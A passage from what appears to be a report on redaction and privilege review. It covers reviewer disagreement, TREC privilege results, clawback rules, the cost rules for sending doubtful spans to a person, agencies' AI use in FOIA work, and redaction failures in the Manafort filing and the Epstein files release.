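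Both parties have an interest in the result. Keeling presented the study on the website of the company that sells the tool, and Cormack and Grossman compared the tool with methods they had developed. The study covers only one legal matter, one review team and one set of instructions, which remain confidential. The opioid lawsuits attracted so much publicity that the results may not apply to lesser-known cases.

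### How often legal reviewers agree

When few documents are relevant, two reviewers can agree on almost everything and still disagree about most of the documents that matter. Researchers therefore measure overlap:

overlap = documents both reviewers mark relevant / documents at least one of them marks relevant

In the Redgrave sample, the expert and the contract lawyers between them marked about 149 documents relevant and agreed on 48, an overlap of 0.32. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which the overlap between different professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. When one expert judged the same documents again later, the overlap was 0.60 to 0.81. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences between people, but even one person's decisions aren't fully consistent.

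Measured recall depends on whose decisions are treated as correct. The contract lawyers found 66% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. If the contract lawyers' decisions had been treated as correct instead, the expert's recall would have been only 39%, because the expert accepted only that share of the documents they considered relevant.

The expert also changed some decisions after seeing the generative tool's reasoning. Redgrave showed the expert that reasoning for 151 documents that the tool had marked relevant and the expert had not. The expert changed ten of them to relevant, and Cameron reports that six more became borderline. If all ten changes were right, the expert had originally missed 12% of the relevant documents in the sample. But no second expert checked whether the changes corrected mistakes or whether the expert had been persuaded to make new ones. Nobody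 tested whether reading the tool's reasoning could also lead the expert to reverse a correct decision to mark a document relevant.

Software trained on inconsistent decisions can do better than the people who made them. S-CAL's decisions had an overlap of 0.36 with the expert's, slightly higher than that of the contract lawyers who trained it. A model learns from patterns across many decisions, so occasional mistakes may partly cancel out, but a redaction model would learn to repeat mistakes that most reviewers share.

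The generative tool offered little control over the balance between recall and precision. It sorted documents into categories, and to reach a recall of 88%, Redgrave counted even "marginal" documents as relevant. Counting only "responsive" and "highly responsive" documents raised the overlap with the expert from 0.28 to 0.42 but lowered recall.

Cormack and Grossman found no principled way to choose between these two cut-offs. An office that wanted to redact everything with more than a 2% chance of being sensitive would need much finer scores.

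### Measured results on privilege

*Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*, by Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, describes the track's test of privilege review. Teams searched 455,449 email messages from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for any that a party could withhold as privileged or as work product. An estimated 20,176 messages, or 4.4%, qualified.

Two teams took part. Backstop and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb submitted four searches, two of which looked for anything *potentially* privileged. In one search of each type, they also used links between related documents. Integreon, a legal services company, submitted one search. The number of missed messages in the table follows from the recall figures.

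| Search | Recall | Precision | Privileged messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backstop and Cleary, broad | 71.5% | 26.4% | 5,750 |
| Backstop and Cleary, broad with links | 63.3% | 30.2% | 7,400 |
| Backstop and Cleary, narrow | 27.1% | 40.2% | 14,700 |
| Backstop and Cleary, narrow with links | 20.1% | 32.7% | 16,100 |
| Integreon | 7.2% | 49.4% | 18,700 |

The search with the highest recall missed more than a quarter of the privileged messages, and almost three-quarters of the messages it selected weren't privileged. In a real lawsuit, it would have leaked fewer than 5,750 privileged messages, because a party hands over only relevant messages. Current software would probably do better than these 16-year-old systems.

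The broad search with links had the highest F1, at 0.41 compared with 0.39 for the other broad search. It missed about 1,650 more privileged messages than the other broad search but wrongly selected about 10,700 fewer harmless ones, so it is the better choice only if a leak is less than about 6.5 times as harmful as wrongly withholding a message. If leaks are more harmful than that, a party that chose by F1 would pick the wrong search.

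Reviewers also often disagreed about privilege. A professional review firm judged 703 messages for privilege twice and reached the same decision on 87% of them. It marked 146 messages as privileged at least once, but only 55 of them both times, an overlap of 0.38. If one set of decisions were treated as correct, the other would have found only about 55% of the privileged messages.

A lawyer who had defined the test for privilege then reviewed 536 messages without seeing the earlier decisions, and changed the result for 175 of them. Many of the 536 were included because a team had appealed or because the two earlier decisions conflicted, so a third overstates the usual error rate. But the lawyer also changed the result for two of 20 messages on which both earlier decisions had agreed, so agreement between two reviewers is useful evidence but doesn't guarantee that they are right.

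### How lawyers use AI for privilege review now

Legal teams often begin a privilege review by searching for keywords such as "attorney", "counsel" and "privilege", according to *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* (2021). People then read the documents that the search finds. This reduces the reading, but the search can miss documents, as Blair and Maron found. For example, an email asking "Can we fire Tom before the audit?" may be a request for legal advice without containing any of those words.

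Whether that email is privileged depends on who sent and received it. It may well be privileged if it went to the company's lawyer, but it probably isn't if the sender also copied in an opposing party. As with the phone number in the boiler email, the text alone may not be enough to decide.

Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) shows how much work supplying this context can take. A lawyer at the firm used Relativity's aiR for Privilege in an antitrust case with about 500,000 documents. It first took a lawyer nearly two weeks to determine whether each lawyer, law firm and outside party was on the client's side, on the opposing side or neutral.

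The tool then predicted whether each document was privileged, gave its reasons and assigned it to a category. One category was for messages to or from a lawyer that contained no apparent legal advice, another was for documents with legal jargon but no apparent lawyer, and another was for borderline cases. The lawyer made little use of the written reasons but found the categories very helpful for deciding what people should check. A redaction system could group doubtful spans by the cause of the doubt. An office could then send unidentified phone numbers to a clerk and disputed opinions to a lawyer.

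The firm estimates that the review cost 75% less than having contract lawyers read every document. The tool favoured recall, so people still had to check many of its decisions, including samples of the documents it had marked as not privileged. The account gives no recall or precision figures, so we can't tell whether the review leaked more or less privileged material than a fully human review would have.

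Companies also sell privilege tools without publishing such figures. Amazon Web Services announced legal features for its AI workspace, Quick, on November 30, 2026, and told reporters the features could help assess privilege. Robinson (2026), in *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures*, reports that neither Amazon nor its e-discovery partner Epiq gave an accuracy or error rate for this work in their announcements. Amazon says lawyers keep control of the final decision, but a lawyer who reviews only the documents a tool flags can't catch the privileged ones it missed.

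### Why a lawsuit can sometimes undo a leak

A party that accidentally hands over a privileged document can often get it back, a procedure that lawyers call clawback. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) preserves the privilege if the party was careful and prompt, and Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B) sets out the steps:

1. The party tells its opponent which information is privileged and why.
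2. The opponent must promptly return, destroy or set aside the information and any copies. If it has already passed the information on, it must take reasonable steps to retrieve it.
3. The opponent can't use or disclose the information until the dispute is resolved, but it can ask the court to decide whether the claim of privilege is valid.

Rule 502(d) allows a federal judge to order that disclosures connected with a case don't waive privilege in that case or in any other federal or state proceeding. Such an order can protect a party without its having to argue later that its precautions were reasonable. Parties can also make their own agreement under Rule 502(e), but it binds only them unless the court includes it in an order.

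Clawback works because the party that produced the document knows who received it, and the court has authority over that recipient. It reduces the harm from a leak but doesn't remove it. The opponent's lawyers can't forget advice they have read, and a party can't ask for a document back until it notices the mistake.

Clawback can still change the best threshold by reducing the average harm from a leak. Suppose leaking a privileged document does 50 units of harm if the opponent can use it but only 5 if the party gets it back, and clawback succeeds nine times in ten. The average harm is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50, or 9.5. If wrongly withholding a document does 1 unit of harm and there is no reviewer, the probability of privilege above which the system should withhold rises from about 2% to 9.5%. If a reviewer is available and each review counts as 0.2 units, the probability below which the system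 should release a document without asking rises from 0.4% to about 2.1%.

A public release has no equivalent procedure. Rule 502 protects privilege and work product, not a witness's privacy. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision in the Park Police case, a court may be unable to stop even a known FOIA requester from using names released by mistake. Once the journalist publishes the boiler email, the office can't identify everyone who has read or copied it, and most of those people have no connection to any court case. A housing office that borrowed the 9.5% threshold from a law firm would release a witness's phone number that had a 9% chance of being private, and it would have no reliable way to get the number back.

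## When to hand a passage to a person, and what that person needs

The rules for choosing whether to redact, release or ask a reviewer assume that the reviewer is always right. With penalties of 50 for a leak, 1 for an over-redaction and 0.2 for a review, the system sends a person every span that is between 0.4% and 80% likely to be sensitive. The phone number in the boiler email, at about 15%, is well inside that range. But legal reviewers often disagree with experts and with each other, and an office whose reviewers make mistakes should ask them about far fewer spans.

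### Two rules for passing on a decision

In selective prediction, a model decides only the cases it is confident about and abstains on the rest. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, describe the aim as deciding as many cases as possible while keeping the accuracy of those decisions above a target. Their rule uses a single number, τ (tau). Applied to redaction, it works like this:

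- Release the span if its probability of being sensitive is below τ.
- Redact it if the probability is above 1 − τ.
- Otherwise, pass it to a person.

If the probabilities are well calibrated, at least a share 1 − τ of the automatic decisions will be right, which is at least 90% when τ is 0.1.

That guarantee is too weak for redaction. The housing office labelled 10,000 spans, of which 200 were sensitive. With corrected probabilities and τ at 0.1, the system would release 9,600 spans and pass 400 to a person. It would be correct on 99.4% of the spans it released, yet it would leak 53 of the 200 sensitive ones. The cost rules avoid this by setting a separate limit for each kind of error.

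Learning to defer also takes account of how well the person would do. As Singh and colleagues describe it, developers train the classifier together with a second component that decides when to hand over a case, based on the expert's accuracy and the cost of a review. For redaction, the system should ask when

r + p × m × C_leak + (1 − p) × w × C_over < cost of the cheaper automatic action

Here m is the chance that the person would release the span if it is sensitive, and w is the chance that they would redact it if it is harmless. Both can vary from span to span. A records clerk may almost never misjudge a phone number but often misjudge a policy opinion, so the system should send the phone numbers to the clerk and the opinions to someone else, even when the model is equally unsure about both.

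To estimate m and w, a senior officer has to recheck a sample of each reviewer's decisions, including the releases. The estimates are rough at first. If a reviewer missed 5 of 50 sensitive spans, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 22%. An estimate also becomes useless when the reviewer leaves, and the FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) puts the Department of Education's loss of FOIA staff at 54%. A small office would do better to start with one average error rate for each type of span.

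### A reviewer who is wrong one time in ten

Suppose that the reviewer wrongly releases 10% of sensitive spans and wrongly redacts 10% of harmless ones. The expected cost of asking is then

0.2 + 0.1 × 50 × p + 0.1 × 1 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 4.9p

Handing the passage to a person has a lower expected loss than releasing it (50p) when p is above 0.3/45.1, or about 0.7%, and a lower expected loss than redacting it (1 − p) when p is below 0.7/5.9, or about 12%.

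| Probability that the span is sensitive | Releasing | Redacting | Asking a perfect reviewer | Asking this reviewer | Best action with this reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.32 | Release |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Ask |
| 15% | 7.50 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.04 | Redact |
| 50% | 25.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.75 | Redact |

Automatic redaction can't leak anything, so its loss is at most 1 per span. A reviewer can leak a span, and this happens more often when spans are more likely to be sensitive. If each span has a 50% chance of being sensitive, the reviewer would leak one in 20, and those leaks alone would bring the average loss to 2.5 per span.

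The reviewer's leaks cause almost all of the change at the upper limit. If the reviewer never leaked but still over-redacted 10% of harmless spans, the band would run from 0.6% to 78%. Contract lawyers in the Redgrave study rejected 34% of relevant documents. If the reviewer leaked sensitive spans at that rate, the band would run only from 0.9% to 3.9%.

The next table shows the expected results for the housing office's 10,000 spans.

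| Method | Spans reviewed | Leaks | Over-redactions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer, 2% threshold | 0 | 20 | 820 | 1,820 |
| 10% errors, old band (0.4% to 80%) | 2,000 | 27 | 181 | 1,941 |
| 10% errors, new band (0.7% to 12%) | 1,600 | 12.5 | 409 | 1,354 |
| Perfect reviewer, old band | 2,000 | 8 | 0 | 800 |

With these reviewers, using the old band is worse overall than having no reviewers. The new band cuts leaks by more than half but more than doubles over-redactions.

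In their tests, Singh and colleagues also found that when a missed case cost ten times as much as a false alarm, handing doubtful cases to people saved money only if those people made mistakes less than 18% of the time. The housing office has different costs, and its band disappears when reviewers get about 40% of both kinds of span wrong.

An agency can't use these figures to justify redacting everything above 12%. In the example, the system would automatically redact 400 spans, including 253 harmless ones, and FOIA requires a legal reason for each redaction. It is better to improve the review. Reducing both error rates to 2% would widen the band to 0.4% to 39%, which would include the phone number again.

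A second reader can also help. If two people read each span independently and either can withhold it, they miss 1% of sensitive spans and redact 19% of harmless ones. Asking both about the phone number would have an expected loss of 0.64, compared with 0.85 for redacting it automatically. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because colleagues with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

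### Asking for a fact instead of a decision

The system can hand over just part of a decision. Joren and colleagues let experts confirm particular facts, and then the model tries again. In their example, a model estimates a 62% chance that a skin lesion is melanoma and abstains because the threshold is 90% confidence. A doctor then confirms two visible features of the lesion, and the model can decide.

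They choose what to ask by calculating how much each answer could change the prediction:

gain = q × (1 − q) × (prediction if true − prediction if false)²

where q is the probability that the fact is true. Suppose there is a 75% chance that 555-0142 is in the office directory. If it is listed, it is harmless, and if it isn't, it is 60% likely to be private. That gives the overall probability of 15%, and the gain from checking is 0.0675. Finding out whether Maria still lives in the building might only move the probability to 10% or 20%. If both answers are equally likely, the gain is 0.0025, so the directory question should come first.

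Checking the directory carries a loss of 0.2. Three times in four, the office can then release the number safely. Otherwise, it redacts the number, with an expected loss of 0.4. The total expected loss is 0.2 + (0.25 × 0.4) = 0.3, compared with 0.85 for automatic redaction and 1.04 for an open-ended review by someone who is wrong 10% of the time. This assumes that the directory is accurate, and Joren and colleagues similarly assume that experts can reliably verify each fact.

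### Choosing what to review first, and who should review it

FOIA offices are understaffed. The FOIA Advisory Committee cites a study of 25 departments and agencies in which FOIA staffing fell by 16% while backlogs rose by 27%. An office that can't review every span in the band should start where review helps most, by comparing the burden of asking a person with the harm risked by the less harmful automatic action.

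With a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, a review saves 0.58 on a span that is 2% likely to be sensitive, 0.38 at 5.5% and 0.24 at 1.2%. If the housing office can review only 600 of the 1,600 spans in the new band, it should choose the 600 that are about 5.5% likely to be sensitive. It would then release the other 1,000 unread and, at 1.2%, leak about 12 sensitive spans, which is a strong reason to hire another reviewer.

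The type of information matters even more. With the earlier losses for a victim's name (200 for a leak and 5 for an over-redaction), a review at a probability of 2.4% reduces the expected loss by about 3.6, six times as much as a review of the best ordinary span. Grouping the spans by document also helps, because a reviewer who has read the boiler email to check the phone number can judge the opinion with little extra effort.

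The right reviewer depends on why the system is unsure. Someone who knows the file can answer factual questions, such as whose number appears in a passage or whether the office had already adopted an inspection policy when an official criticised it. A lawyer should decide legal questions, such as whether the deliberative process privilege covers that criticism. If a passage raises both kinds of question, the office should usually settle the facts first, because they may make the legal question unnecessary.

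The office should also record the answers. The lawyer's interpretation may apply to hundreds of similar passages, while the clerk's answer applies only to one number, wherever it appears in the records.

### What happens while a span waits

A span should stay redacted until someone decides whether to release it, because the office can't undo a leak. The office can still send the journalist the rest of the email. It should mark the gap "awaiting review" rather than "Exemption 6", since nobody has yet decided that the exemption applies.

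Without a deadline, a span waiting for review is simply withheld. FOIA gives agencies 20 working days to respond, and another 10 in unusual circumstances (Baron and Wilczek, *FOIA's Future*, 2026). The FOIA Advisory Committee reports that agencies rarely meet the 20-day limit except on the simplest requests. Simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days, according to Adam Marshall's article for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the earlier example, hiding a sentence for a year did a fifth as much harm as hiding it permanently. On a scale where an over-redaction counts as 1, a year's wait therefore counts as 0.2, as much as the review itself.

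The system should give each reviewer a few days and then pass any undecided span to a named senior officer, who must either identify an exemption and a foreseeable harm or release the text before the legal deadline. Automatically releasing overdue spans would leak the most when the office was busiest, while making their redactions permanent would let the office withhold text just by being slow. Release by default would be more reasonable for a mild policy opinion, where a leak does little harm.

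An office also has to watch the size of the queue. If the system sends 1,600 spans a week to people who can review 1,000, the backlog grows by 600 a week whatever the deadline is. The office then has to hire reviewers, improve the detector or narrow the review band.

### Removing part of a detail or asking the person affected

Sometimes the office can remove part of a detail, as court filers do when they leave only the year of a birth date.

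Suppose revealing only the year does a tenth as much harm as revealing the whole date, and a reader entitled to the whole date loses 30% of its value. The expected loss is then 5p + 0.3 × (1 − p), or 0.3 + 4.7p. That is slightly less than the expected loss from asking the reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, and the system can reveal the year immediately. But the office still has to check the year against the other details in the release.

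The office could also ask Maria. She knows whether the number is hers and whether her landlord already has it, and she may know of a danger that isn't in the file. If she agreed to its release, most of the reason for withholding the number would be gone, but if she objected, the agency would still have to apply the exemption itself. Asking her takes time and can expose her. An official could call 555-0142 to find out whose number it is, but shouldn't mention the witness statement before knowing who has answered.

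### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer who sees only "555-0142, 15%" can do little more than guess. For this span, a useful screen would show:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Passage in context | The whole email, with the number highlighted, and links to other records that contain it |
| Proposed exemption | Exemption 6, personal privacy |
| Reason | The number may be a tenant's private mobile |
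| Source of doubt | Nothing in the email shows whose number it is |
| Next step | Look in the office directory |

The source of doubt is the most useful item because the reviewer then knows what to check. The full email matters because the reviewer may notice something the system missed, such as the clause about where Maria lives.

Accepting a suggested redaction should take as much effort as rejecting it. If a reviewer can accept with one click but must write a paragraph to reject, the office will over-redact. Since the law requires a reason for withholding text, the reviewer should have to confirm the exemption and the harm before accepting.

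### Whether suggestions make reviewers better

Software can save reviewers time by finding passages and putting them in a useful order. Baron and Wilczek think early research shows promise for greatly speeding up human review of exempt material. They cite Graham McDonald's 2019 doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, which proposed using a sensitivity classifier to choose which documents people should review first.

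There is less evidence on whether suggestions improve the decisions themselves. Singh and colleagues describe experiments by Straitouri and others in which people made better decisions when software gave them a shortlist of likely answers. A shortlist could help a reviewer choose among nine exemptions, but it would help less in deciding whether to redact or release a doubtful span, because it would contain both options.

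Suggestions can also make reviewers' decisions worse. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system even over one's own judgement. The expert in the Redgrave study who changed ten decisions after reading an AI tool's reasoning may have shown this bias.

Suppose the reviewer alone is wrong 10% of the time, and the system's suggestions are wrong 20% of the time for both sensitive and harmless spans. If the reviewer accepts half of the suggestions without reading the passage, the combined error rate is 15%, and the review band shrinks from 0.7–12% to about 0.8–8%. The suggestions would help only if they were more accurate than the reviewer, which is unlikely because the system sends people the spans it is least sure about.

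An office can measure this effect by hiding the suggestion for a random sample of spans and comparing those decisions with the rest, using a senior officer's judgement as the answer key. It can also insert deliberately wrong suggestions and count how many the reviewers correct, as long as someone removes any that remain before release. A high acceptance rate isn't enough, because it could mean either that the suggestions are good or that nobody is reading them.

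### How US agencies use AI in redaction

Baron and Wilczek write that 18.6% of respondents to the National Archives' 2024 survey of federal agencies reported using some form of AI in FOIA work. Most of the tools they describe search for keywords, remove duplicates or redact patterns such as Social Security numbers. The office at the Archives that oversees FOIA said that AI can't replace a professional's judgement about exemptions and foreseeable harm.

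Agencies now plan to use AI much more widely. *The Washington Post* reported on several of these plans in September 2026. According to a summary of that report, 24matins' *L'IA va aider l'État américain à noircir ses documents* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) aimed to use AI on more than 10% of its FOIA requests, or roughly 100,000 to 140,000 documents, by the end of that month. The table combines this summary with Yildirim's account.

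| Agency | Supplier | Task | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS | Google | Suggesting redactions | DHS staff |
| Department of the Interior | Microsoft | Finding messages that attorney–client privilege may cover | Agency employees |
| Department of Justice | Veritone | Redacting video | Agency employees |

However, people may not make every decision that affects the release. FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing* describes another tool at Customs and Border Protection, RelativityOne, which learns from reviewers and can then label documents as relevant or irrelevant by itself. If it wrongly labels the boiler email irrelevant and nobody checks, no one will consider what to redact from it.

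DHS's inventory of AI uses lists FOIA redaction as not "high-impact", so the tool doesn't have to meet the stricter federal requirements for managing risk. Marshall argues that the White House budget office was wrong to leave FOIA out of the categories it presumes to be high-impact. He adds that the Justice Department still hasn't issued the guidance on AI in FOIA work that a subcommittee of the FOIA Advisory Committee requested in 2024.

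Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told FedScoop that AI trained on past responses would copy agencies' habit of redacting too much. More than 600 FOIA specialists have left the federal government since January 2025, nearly 100 of them from DHS, and Kunkler doubts that the remaining staff have time to check the AI's output carefully.

### The health department's test

Robles (2026), in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*, reported on November 30 that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was testing AI in FOIA processing. According to HHS's more detailed *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, the system searches for records, proposes redactions and gives a reason for each decision. Human analysts review and approve all of its suggestions.

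In one run, the system processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, or about 11 per page. If an analyst spent only five seconds on each, checking them would take about 207 hours, or 26 working days. The software's speed is therefore a poor guide to how soon a requester would get the records. It also pressures analysts to approve suggestions without reading them.

HHS reports an error rate below 5% for the records submitted for its review, but doesn't define an error. If the rate refers to individual redactions, as many as 7,400 of those 148,813 redactions could be wrong. If it refers to pages with at least one mistake, up to about 650 pages could be affected.

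HHS also states that "in the pages manually reviewed", the system left no name, personal address or identifying number unredacted. But it doesn't say how many pages that was, so the result can't show how often the system misses such details. The result also doesn't show how much harmless text the system blacked out.

### Evidence from the United Kingdom

British authorities seem to have started later. For *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, Chen (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 44 public bodies in government, healthcare and higher education, and only one was actively using AI for redaction. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and it predates the current American plans, so it can't show how common these tools are in Britain now.

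UK data protection law limits decisions made entirely by machines, and Chen interprets it as requiring human involvement in automated redaction. But half of the authorities said they had no formal redaction policy, and Chen found gaps in staff training. A reviewer at an authority without a policy could have the final say over a suggested redaction with no written standard to judge it by.

The amount of review needed can also affect whether a requester gets anything. Chen cites a case in which Salford City Council successfully argued that it could refuse a request because redaction would be too burdensome. A system that sends people fewer but better-chosen questions could weaken that argument.

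## How redactions fail in court filings and in the Epstein files

Even if a reviewer correctly decides to withhold the phone number in the boiler email, the journalist may still be able to read it. The office might leave the digits in the file, leave them in another copy of the email, or release something else that reveals them. Each of these failures has its own remedy.

| Failure | Example from the boiler email | Remedy |
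|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text | The detector misses the phone number, or a reviewer wrongly releases it | A better detector, calibrated scores and better review |
| Covered text | The office draws a black box over the number but leaves the digits in the file | Software that deletes the text, and a check of the finished file |
| Inferable text | The office deletes "Maria", but another document names the tenant above the boiler room | A check of the whole release, including earlier ones |

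Calibration only helps with text that hasn't been marked for redaction. If the system is 99% sure that a number is private and the office covers the digits without deleting them, the number leaks even though the score was right.

### Social Security numbers that nobody removed

Filers in US federal courts normally have to shorten Social Security numbers. In a 2010 study, the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, searched almost 10 million documents filed over two months in the district and bankruptcy courts. It found 2,899 documents with at least one complete Social Security number, or roughly one in 3,400. About 17% of those documents appeared to qualify for an exemption from the redaction rule.

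The Center's 2015 study covered about 3.9 million documents from a single month and found about 5,400 with complete numbers, or one in 720. That is almost five times the earlier rate. Filers may have become more careless, but a different search method or mix of filings could also explain the increase.

Both rates look low partly because most court documents never contained a Social Security number. Measuring how often filers forget to redact one would require dividing by the number of documents that originally contained one, which nobody can count from the public copies. The studies also looked for one of the easiest identifiers to recognise, and a search for nine digits can't find a child's name or a witness's address.

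### Text left under a black box

A PDF page is a list of drawing instructions, such as "put these letters here" and "draw a filled rectangle there". A proper redaction tool deletes the letters from the file. If a lawyer instead covers them with a black rectangle using an ordinary drawing tool, they disappear from view but stay in the file, and anyone who selects and copies that part of the page may get them back.

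In 2011, Timothy B. Lee, then a researcher at Princeton University, searched about 1.8 million federal court documents for redactions that left the covered text in the file. Volunteers had collected the documents from PACER with a browser extension called RECAP. Lee's software looked for rectangles of the kind people use for redaction, then checked for text underneath. About 2,000 documents had such rectangles, and 194 of those still contained the hidden text.

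About 130 of the failures came from commercial lawsuits and exposed trade secrets such as sales figures. Others exposed medical information, addresses, birth dates, and the names of witnesses, jurors and a minor.

Redactions failed in about 10% of the documents with redaction rectangles, but in only one in 9,300 of all the documents. The 10% figure is more useful to an office that redacts records, although it may not apply to every office, because the volunteers didn't choose documents at random and the software couldn't assess pages redacted on paper and then scanned.

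The best-known failure of this kind came on January 8, 2019, in the case of Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman. Prosecutors had accused him of lying to them after he agreed to cooperate. His lawyers filed a response with several passages blacked out, and reporters found that they could copy the text underneath. It revealed an accusation that Manafort had shared polling data from the 2016 campaign with Konstantin Kilimnik, an associate whom the FBI had linked to Russian intelligence. The lawyers filed a corrected version, but the news was already public.

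The lawyers knew which passages they wanted to hide, so a better detector would not have helped. They could have caught the failure in less than a minute by opening the finished file and trying to copy the text.

### Gaps that narrow down a name

Deleting the text may still leave clues. The length of a gap limits which words could have filled it, and in many PDFs the exact positions of the remaining letters reveal more. A reader with a list of possible names can rule out those that don't fit.

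In *Story Beyond the Eye* (2023), Maxwell Bland, Anushya Iyer and Kirill Levchenko of the University of Illinois examined 11 popular redaction tools and found that the tools left behind information about the deleted text. They also worked out the text behind hundreds of redactions in real documents, including reports by inspectors general and responses to FOIA requests.

The risk that a gap's length will reveal the redacted text is greatest when the text is short and there are few things it could be. Many different sentences could fill a three-line gap, but if only five people attended a meeting, the length of the gap might be enough to identify the one whose name is missing.

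### A law that limited what the government could hide

The release of the Epstein files involved all three failures, and people also disputed whether the government had hidden too much. Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. In November 2025 Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, by 427 votes to 1 in the House and unanimously in the Senate.

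The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) sets out the law's terms. The attorney general had 30 days to publish all the Justice Department's unclassified records on Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell, who was convicted of helping Epstein, in a searchable form. The department could withhold only five kinds of material:

- information that identifies victims, and personal or medical files whose release would clearly invade their privacy
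- child sexual abuse material
- information that would jeopardise an active investigation or prosecution, if the withholding is narrow and temporary
- images of death, physical abuse or injury
- properly classified information about defence or foreign policy.

The law forbids withholding anything because it is embarrassing, politically sensitive or harmful to someone's reputation. It also requires a written justification for every redaction, published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

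The new law allows far fewer redactions than FOIA. The court thought FOIA's privacy and law enforcement exemptions would probably cover the names of people who exchanged emails with Epstein. A model trained on the department's past FOIA decisions would therefore have learned to withhold some names that Congress wanted released. Adjusting its threshold wouldn't fix this, because those decisions applied a different legal standard.

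### How 500 people reviewed the files

The Justice Department described its work on the files in a letter to Congress, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026). The department collected more than 6 million pages and released nearly 3.5 million, along with thousands of videos and images. More than 500 people did the first review, and 40 specialist attorneys then checked a sample of their decisions. Federal prosecutors in New York searched some of the material again for known victims' names, read the most sensitive categories, and checked a random sample of the rest.

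The department published files on four days in December and made its largest release on January 30, 2026, six weeks after the deadline. If 500 people had split the 6 million pages equally over the 72 days from the law's signing to that release, each would have had to review about 167 pages a day, including weekends and holidays.

The Justice Department's instructions to reviewers, *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (January 4, 2026), are public. The department gave reviewers a confidential list of victims' names, which the review software highlighted, but warned that the highlighting could miss misspelled names and didn't work on spreadsheets or images. It also told reviewers to look for clues that someone not on the list was a victim, and to email a central address if in doubt.

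That is a reasonable way to escalate a doubtful name. Reviewers had much less help with foreign-language documents and files that wouldn't open. They tagged these and moved on, and the department released none of them, even though nobody had decided that the law allowed it to withhold them.

The department used a very low threshold for redacting pictures. Reviewers had to hide the face of every woman except Maxwell and well-known public figures, because they couldn't tell from a picture whether someone was a victim. The department redacted videos that looked like commercial pornography for the same reason. This makes sense if exposing a victim is much worse than hiding a stranger's face, but it leads to many unnecessary redactions.

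For names in text, by contrast, reviewers relied heavily on the list. If a victim wasn't on it, her name wasn't highlighted, and a busy reviewer had to recognize her from the context. The department could therefore hide too much in photographs and too little in emails, and raising or lowering the redaction threshold would not have corrected both.

### Text that readers recovered in December

Soon after the first releases, *The Guardian* and other news organisations reported that readers could recover blacked-out text from some files on the department's website by copying and pasting it. One of these files was an exhibit from a lawsuit the US Virgin Islands had brought against the executors of Epstein's estate. The hidden passages described payments to young women.

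This was the same failure as in the Manafort filing, but the department's reviewers may not have caused it. The PDF Association, an industry group for the file format, examined the department's main December releases and found that the redactions had properly removed the text under the black boxes. The faulty exhibit was in a separate collection of court records, so its redactions probably came from the original lawsuit. The Justice Department later told Congress that it had left existing redactions in place when it published documents obtained from third parties.

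An office that publishes a document someone else redacted needs to test the redactions as carefully as its own, because a failed redaction exposes the people described in the hidden text no matter who made it.

### How the release exposed victims

On February 2, 2026, three days after the largest release, the Justice Department wrote to two federal judges in New York that it had taken down several thousand documents and media files that might have identified victims. Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, signed the letter. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the victims' lawyers said the exposure had begun with the December 20 release. They called the harm "irreversible" and said it had led to "suffering and fear for personal safety".

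Estimates of the number of people affected vary. Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist who is suing the Justice Department, alleges in *Complaint* that the files revealed the names of at least 43 victims, more than two dozen of whom were abused as minors. She also alleges that some of the names appeared over 100 times and that the release included dozens of nude photographs of young women or girls. A separate case in California concerns more than 100 survivors, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*.

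The department's letters suggest that one of several causes was an incomplete and changing list of victims. In December the Justice Department (2025) told Congress that one of its offices had supplied more information about victims that week, so staff had to review some material again. On February 5 it told the New York judges that victims and their lawyers were still identifying new victims, nicknames, email addresses and family names, in a letter described in Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026), an NPR report. Each addition meant that documents reviewers had already cleared could contain text that still needed redacting.

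Another cause is duplication. Several offices had shared files during the investigations, so the department held many copies of the same email, and different people reviewed them. The department conceded in its January letter that inconsistencies "will likely exist" between copies.

Duplicates make leaks much more likely, because one exposed copy undoes the correct redactions in all the others. Suppose the boiler email appears in five threads, and each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing Maria's number. The chance that at least one copy exposes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. For a name that appears 100 times, even a 2% chance of missing each one would lead to at least one leak 87% of the time. Reviewers' mistakes aren't fully independent, so the real chances would be lower.

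Michigan Public reports that some victims were also easy to identify because their first names appeared in one document and their last names in another. The review protocol asked reviewers to remove details such as a victim's school, job or relatives, but it told them to look for such details within each document. A reviewer who sees only a first name may have no reason to think that another file contains the surname.

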